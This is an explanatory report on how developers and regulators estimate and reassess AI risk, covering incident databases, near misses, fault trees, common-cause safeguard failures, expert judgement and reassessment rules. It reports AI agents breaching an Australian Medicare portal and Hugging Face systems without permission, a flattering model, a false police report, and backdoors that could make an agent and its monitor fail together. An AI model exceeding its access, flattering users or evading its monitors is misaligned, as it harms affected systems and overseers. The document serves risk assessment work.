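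In three of the five cases, developers could search records of their agents' past work. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. Privacy rules often prevent a similar search of users' conversations. The number of incidents found in testing may partly reflect how well developers record their tests.

### Incident databases

Public databases collect incidents from many companies. Editors of the AI Incident Database group news articles and other public reports by incident. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to find incidents in news articles. It also covers hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

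Both depend heavily on what reaches the press. A failure in a private conversation is unlikely to appear unless the user tells someone, and the Medicare breach couldn't have appeared before September. Failures in places or languages with little press coverage are also easier to miss. A database may therefore contain many fairly harmless mistakes by famous chatbots and few serious ones by obscure business software.

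Incidents are also hard to count. The Medicare breach was one of several events in which OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without permission that June. Bot Mutiny counts four affected systems. A database could record one incident or four, and software that failed to group the news articles about these events might record dozens. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, so they could count as three or six. Adding two databases together would count many incidents twice, because many will be in both.

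The most serious limitation of incident reports is that they usually lack data on how much a system was used, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. ChatGPT's weekly users increased by about 70% between mid-2025 and September 2026. If reported incidents rose by the same percentage, the rate per user might not have changed. Reports could also rise because more journalists were looking for such stories.

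Anthropic published the size of its searches, which most incident reports leave out, but the figures don't give a useful rate. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million records is one in about 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,500 times lower, mainly because the larger search included many records unrelated to hacking. A more useful denominator would be the number of cybersecurity tests in which a model really had internet access.

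Incident databases are much better for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought of. Once a developer knows that an agent might submit a false police report, they can define that behaviour for a grader and search for it. They can also check which past incidents their current tests would have caught.

Incident reports work best when they explain the cause in detail. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called OpenAI's first post about GPT-4o's flattery "relatively thin". He likened OpenAI's longer account to a good post-mortem of a computer outage. Other developers can use that account to check whether they also reward a model for users' approval and then use that approval to decide whether the model is ready for release.

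### Near misses in aviation and AI

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly avoided the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

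The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report their mistakes to NASA in confidence. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns with regulators, airlines and manufacturers. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

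Like AI incident databases, these reports lack the denominator needed to calculate how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary. Airlines can fill part of the gap with data recorded automatically on ordinary flights. If an airline's software finds 50 dangerously fast approaches in 100,000 landings, the airline knows the rate for that kind of near miss without relying on pilots to report it.

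Near misses are more common than disasters, so it is easier to measure how often they happen. The probability of serious harm can then be written as

P(harm) = P(near miss or harm) × P(harm, given a near miss or harm).

Suppose a developer runs three million tests and finds 300 near misses but no serious harm. The probability of a near miss is about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, the probability that a near miss turns into serious harm is below about 1%, so the probability of serious harm in any one test is below about one in a million. Applying the rule directly to the three million tests gives the same limit, so counting near misses hasn't improved the estimate.

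The developer can lower this limit by separately testing whatever prevented the harm. If a filter stopped all 300 false reports, the developer could send 30,000 more to a copy of that filter. If it stopped all of them too, the limit on the second probability would fall to about one in 10,000, and the overall limit to about one in 100 million. This assumes that the 30,000 reports resemble the ones a model would really send, and that no other route leads to harm.

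AI developers have some parts of aviation's system. Google published an account of a training mistake that affected no users. Anthropic's search of 481 million records resembles an airline's check of its flight data, but airlines check routinely, while Anthropic searched after discovering serious incidents. METR's planned review would add outside scrutiny. But AI has no equivalent of NASA's system, which lets staff at any company report near misses to an independent body, with established protection from punishment, and tells other companies about them.

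Quicker detection would also help developers learn from their own incidents. OpenAI's agent breached Australia's Medicare portal in June, and its models compromised Hugging Face's systems in July. If OpenAI had noticed the June breach immediately, it would have known before the Hugging Face incident that its agents could break into real systems.

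## Risk models, expert judgement and rules for reassessment

A developer may need to estimate the risk of a failure that nobody has seen, in a system that nobody has used yet. One way, which engineers call probabilistic risk assessment, is to break the failure into steps, estimate the probability of each, and combine the probabilities. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear plant operators use it to estimate how likely different chains of events are to damage a reactor core.

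### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harmful outcome and works backwards to its causes. For example, an AI agent runs a harmful command only if it issues the command, a software filter lets it through and the user approves it. All three have to happen, so the engineer multiplies their probabilities. The agent might issue the command because of a backdoor or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. If these causes are independent and their probabilities, a and b, are small, the chance of at least one is almost exactly a + b.

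An event tree starts from a first event and works forwards. Suppose people give an agent ten million tasks a day, and one task in 10,000 leads it to a page with a malicious instruction:

1. The agent reads 1,000 such pages a day.
2. It obeys one in ten of the instructions, which makes 100 harmful commands.
3. The filter misses one harmful command in 100, so one gets through.
4. The user approves one in ten of those that get through.

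The agent therefore runs a harmful command about once every ten days, or 36.5 times a year. The rate used for each step has to apply to the cases that reach that step. If the filter misses one in 100 harmful commands overall, it may miss a larger share of those that come from an agent that has been fooled, because an instruction disguised well enough to fool the agent may also produce a well-disguised command.

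Researchers disagree about how much such trees can contribute to AI safety. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They selected ten for AI companies but left out fault trees and event trees, which they think may be too simple on their own for catastrophic risks, because such risks also depend on political and economic factors. They do recommend bow tie analysis, which uses a diagram with the risk in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. Assessors mark the safeguards on each side to see which causes have none.

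A more basic problem is that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as an engineer can with a power grid. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. They still think probabilistic risk assessment is worth adapting. In their version, assessors work through a catalogue of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, trace how each could lead to harm, and record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate.

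Trees seem most useful for the safeguards around a model, which have separate parts. For example, an engineer can test a filter on thousands of harmful commands even if nobody knows why the model issues them.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But suppose 5% of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that defeats all three. If p is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all three fail is approximately

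βp + ((1 − β)p)³.

With p at 0.01 and β at 0.05, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is less than 0.000001. The three safeguards then fail together about once in 2,000 times, 500 times as often as the first calculation gave.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 9,900 |
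| 5% | 1 in 2,000 |

If the share is 5%, adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness reduces the risk by only about 0.2%. Finding and removing the common cause would reduce it far more.

Even if only 0.01% of a safeguard's failures have a common cause, the risk doubles, and it is hard to show that the true share is lower. By the rule of three, a developer would have to examine about 30,000 failures and find no common cause in any of them. If the safeguard fails once per 100 tests, that would take three million tests.

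Poisoned data could be such a common cause. A developer who uses one language model to monitor another may build both from the same pretrained model. If that model contains a backdoor, one trigger could make the agent issue a harmful command and make the monitor label it safe. For a deliberate attack, the 5% in the example could therefore be close to 100%.

Using a monitor from a different company would reduce this risk but might not eliminate it, because both companies may have trained on the same web pages. A safeguard that doesn't use a language model, such as a computer isolated from the internet, can't share the backdoor, but it could still fail for the same reason as other safeguards. For example, an engineer who sets up both the isolation and the filter may make the same mistake in each.

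### Asking experts for probabilities

When tests can't supply a probability, assessors can ask experts for one. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi technique. In its usual form, experts give their estimates anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. Koessler and Schuett also suggest cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate how much one event would change the probability of another. An assessor could use it to investigate common causes of failure, for example by asking how likely the monitor is to fail if the agent already has.

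How the assessor combines the experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the yearly probability of a disaster at one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Their average is about one in 4,500, almost all of it from the most worried expert. Their median is one in 100,000, about 22 times lower. Neither is obviously right, because the average can depend heavily on one expert, while the median wouldn't change even if the most worried expert's estimate rose from one in 1,000 to one in two. The assessor should publish all five estimates, since either summary alone would hide the disagreement.

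Assessors sometimes give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. This helps if those questions resemble the one being assessed, but there is no set of past AI catastrophes to draw them from. Experts can also misjudge how far AI has already come. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, the median expert in biology and biosecurity put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problems. Most experts expected this to happen after 2030, but testing suggested that one model had already done it by April 2025.

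Companies often express such judgements in words. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight main claims, including that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support this one, each describing such misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on different grounds, such as experience with earlier models and Anthropic's own tests.

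Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. One limitation Anthropic lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, both the current tests and the good record of earlier models could be misleading. The report also contains Claude's own review of the assessment, which may catch errors in the reasoning, but a misaligned Claude might not point out the evidence against itself.

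### False precision and updating

Critics object that calculations like these turn guesses into numbers that look like measurements. In the agent example, the figure of 36.5 harmful commands a year comes from multiplying the number of tasks by four probabilities. If each probability could be three times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere from one every two years to about 3,000 a year. Such extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, because some would cancel out, but much more likely if the same optimistic person made all four estimates.

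Wisakanto and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They ask assessors to choose a band, such as 10 to 100 a year, instead of an exact number. They also argue that current assessments often leave their assumptions unstated, so nobody can check them. A critic has little to dispute if a developer writes only that the risk is "low", but if the developer writes that users will approve one in ten harmful commands, the critic can show a hundred such commands to real users and count the approvals.

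That is a good reason to make the calculation, but it doesn't make the total reliable. A tree omits every route to harm that the people who built it didn't think of, and widening the uncertainty bands on the known routes doesn't account for the missing ones. The total is therefore more useful for comparing two designs, or for finding the estimate that matters most, than for showing that a system is safe.

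A model of this kind also makes it easy to recalculate the risk when something changes. In the example, suppose each harmful command does $10,000 of damage on average:

| Change | Harmful commands a year | Average damage | Expected damage a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5 | $10,000 | $365,000 |
| Twice as many tasks | 73 | $10,000 | $730,000 |
| Users approve everything | 365 | $10,000 | $3.65 million |
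| Agent can make bank payments | 36.5 | $100,000 | $3.65 million |
| All three | 730 | $100,000 | $73 million |

The first change raises exposure, the second raises the probability of failure and the third raises severity. Their effects multiply, so together they make the expected damage 200 times larger. Three teams might each approve one of these changes without noticing the combined effect.

New evidence can update an expert's estimate too. Suppose an expert thinks a system fails once in 100,000 uses. The assessor can treat this opinion as if it were a record of a failures in b uses. After n more uses with k failures, the new estimate is

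(a + k)/(b + n).

Suppose an expert estimates that a system fails once in 100,000 uses. If the assessor gives this opinion the weight of one failure in 100,000 observed uses, then 900,000 further uses without a failure lower the estimate to one in a million. If one of those further uses fails, the estimate is two in a million. But if the assessor gives the opinion the weight of 100 failures in ten million uses, 900,000 uses without a failure lower the estimate only to about one in 109,000. The assessor should choose the weight before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they want.

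### What companies have promised to reassess

A reassessment condition ensures that somebody repeats the calculation. Anthropic sets out its conditions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must also publish an analysis of an individual model's risks if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. It must do the same within 30 days if it decides that a model used inside the company could pose significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated AI research.

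Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. About once a year, another organisation checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions about risk were right.

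Anthropic's experience suggests that fixed testing dates have drawbacks. Its first policy required tests at least every three months, and in 2024 it completed one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) explains that the delay allowed better tests, and that it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed ones. A longer interval can improve each assessment, but it also leaves more time for the system to change. A system used ten million times a day is used about 1.8 billion times in six months.

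Developers can also tie the interval between tests to the model's growth. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's policy from later that year used a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Such conditions trigger a test when small changes add up, even if no single change would seem significant. If ten updates each raise a failure rate by 30%, the final rate is almost 14 times the original.

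One of OpenAI's two overlapping frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers models with dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests every frontier model it plans to release, agents substantially more capable than earlier ones, and smaller updates that prove unexpectedly capable. It also reassesses an existing model if a significant change in how people can use it, such as a major new feature, means the old assessment no longer applies. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

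OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company follows California's law on frontier AI and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has good reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold. The framework's examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that increases risk, and a serious incident. OpenAI also decides every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model meets the Code's criteria for being at least as safe as a comparable one.

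The *Preparedness Framework* had its first major test in August 2026, when OpenAI found that Astra, still in development, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This finding led to a reassessment of the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* and said the model required stronger safeguards.

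In the Hugging Face breach that July, a judgement about capability had the opposite effect. OpenAI's chief scientist told reporters that the company was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since made a new kind of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from 2023.

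### What governments require

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants, to collect and analyse performance data for as long as their systems are in use. If a provider substantially modifies a system, it must repeat the assessment that allowed the system onto the market. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

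In the United States, a manufacturer of medical AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and what could go wrong. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. Any other change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still needs one. This works well for planned updates to a model, but a plan can't cover an unexpected change in the patients.

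The US Department of Defense published a guide to managing the cybersecurity risks of AI in military systems (DoD, 2025). It advises organisations to review a system's security category at least whenever they renew its authorisation to operate. The official who authorises the system decides whether to change the category. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in operation, but organisations should use it in their yearly reviews of security controls. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept.

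| Rules | What leads to a new assessment | Regular interval | Who decides or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | A much more capable public model, or a riskier internal one | 3 to 6 months | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | A new frontier model, a much more capable agent or update, or a significant change in how people can use a model | None stated for each model | Company leaders, advised by an internal group |
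| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the EU Code of Practice | A sign that the grounds for accepting the risk no longer hold | A check every 6 months, with exemptions | OpenAI, with its Irish company's board overseeing EU risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A substantial modification | Continuous monitoring | The provider, in some cases an independent body, and national authorities |
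| FDA, planned changes to medical AI | A significant change outside the accepted plan | None for the plan itself | The FDA |
| DoD, AI cybersecurity guide | Renewal of the system's authorisation, and updates where feasible | Yearly review of controls | The official who authorises the system |

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their access could reveal problems that a published report would leave out.

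### Duties to report incidents

An incident can lead other developers and regulators to reassess a risk, but only if they hear about it. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or ten days if someone has died and two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. The Code of Practice sets similar deadlines for the largest general-purpose models. California's law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Manufacturers of medical devices in the United States generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the FDA.

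All these deadlines start when someone learns of the incident. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the Medicare breach, then another 29 days to tell the agency. A 15-day deadline would have shortened only the second delay.

The definitions of harm matter as much as the deadlines. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers severe harm, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a chatbot's wrong advice about medicine doses killed one person a day, 365 people would die in a year, but no single incident would kill more than one. OpenAI says that its other safety work covers harms below these thresholds, and Anthropic deals with many risks outside its scaling policy, but those programmes don't necessarily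 come with the same public commitments to reassess.

### Changes that these conditions could miss

A much more capable new model would meet most of these conditions, and it is also the easiest change to notice. Changes in how people use an unchanged model are less likely to meet them. For example, growth in the number of vulnerable users would raise the expected number of failures without changing the model's capabilities. OpenAI's examples include riskier use, and Anthropic has to publish a report within six months whatever happens. But neither company's rules set a level of use that requires a new assessment, so somebody has to notice the growth and judge that it matters.

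Rules for reassessment can also miss training that changes a model's behaviour without improving its abilities. In the experiments on poisoned data, backdoored models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks. The *Preparedness Framework* ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for a fine-tuned version of a model that was below its High capability threshold, unless OpenAI has reason to think the new version is much more capable. A few hundred poisoned examples would not give OpenAI a reason to think so. Anthropic's risk reports cover misalignment as well as capability, so they are better suited to finding this kind of change, if Anthropic's tests can detect it.

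Changes outside the developer's control, such as a hospital redefining a field in its records or a user publishing a prompt that defeats a safeguard, are even harder to detect. The AI Act's continuous monitoring could catch them, but only in high-risk systems and only if the provider collects the right data. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model may never tell the original developer what it has done.

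Halting new releases wouldn't stop these changes either, because people will keep finding new uses for the models already available. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up.

Developers could close part of this gap by tying reassessment to things they already count or control. For example, they could repeat an assessment whenever use by a known at-risk group doubles, an agent gets a tool that can spend money or send messages, or a supplier changes the data behind a fine-tuned model. They would then not have to judge whether the risk has become significant before doing the assessment meant to determine that.
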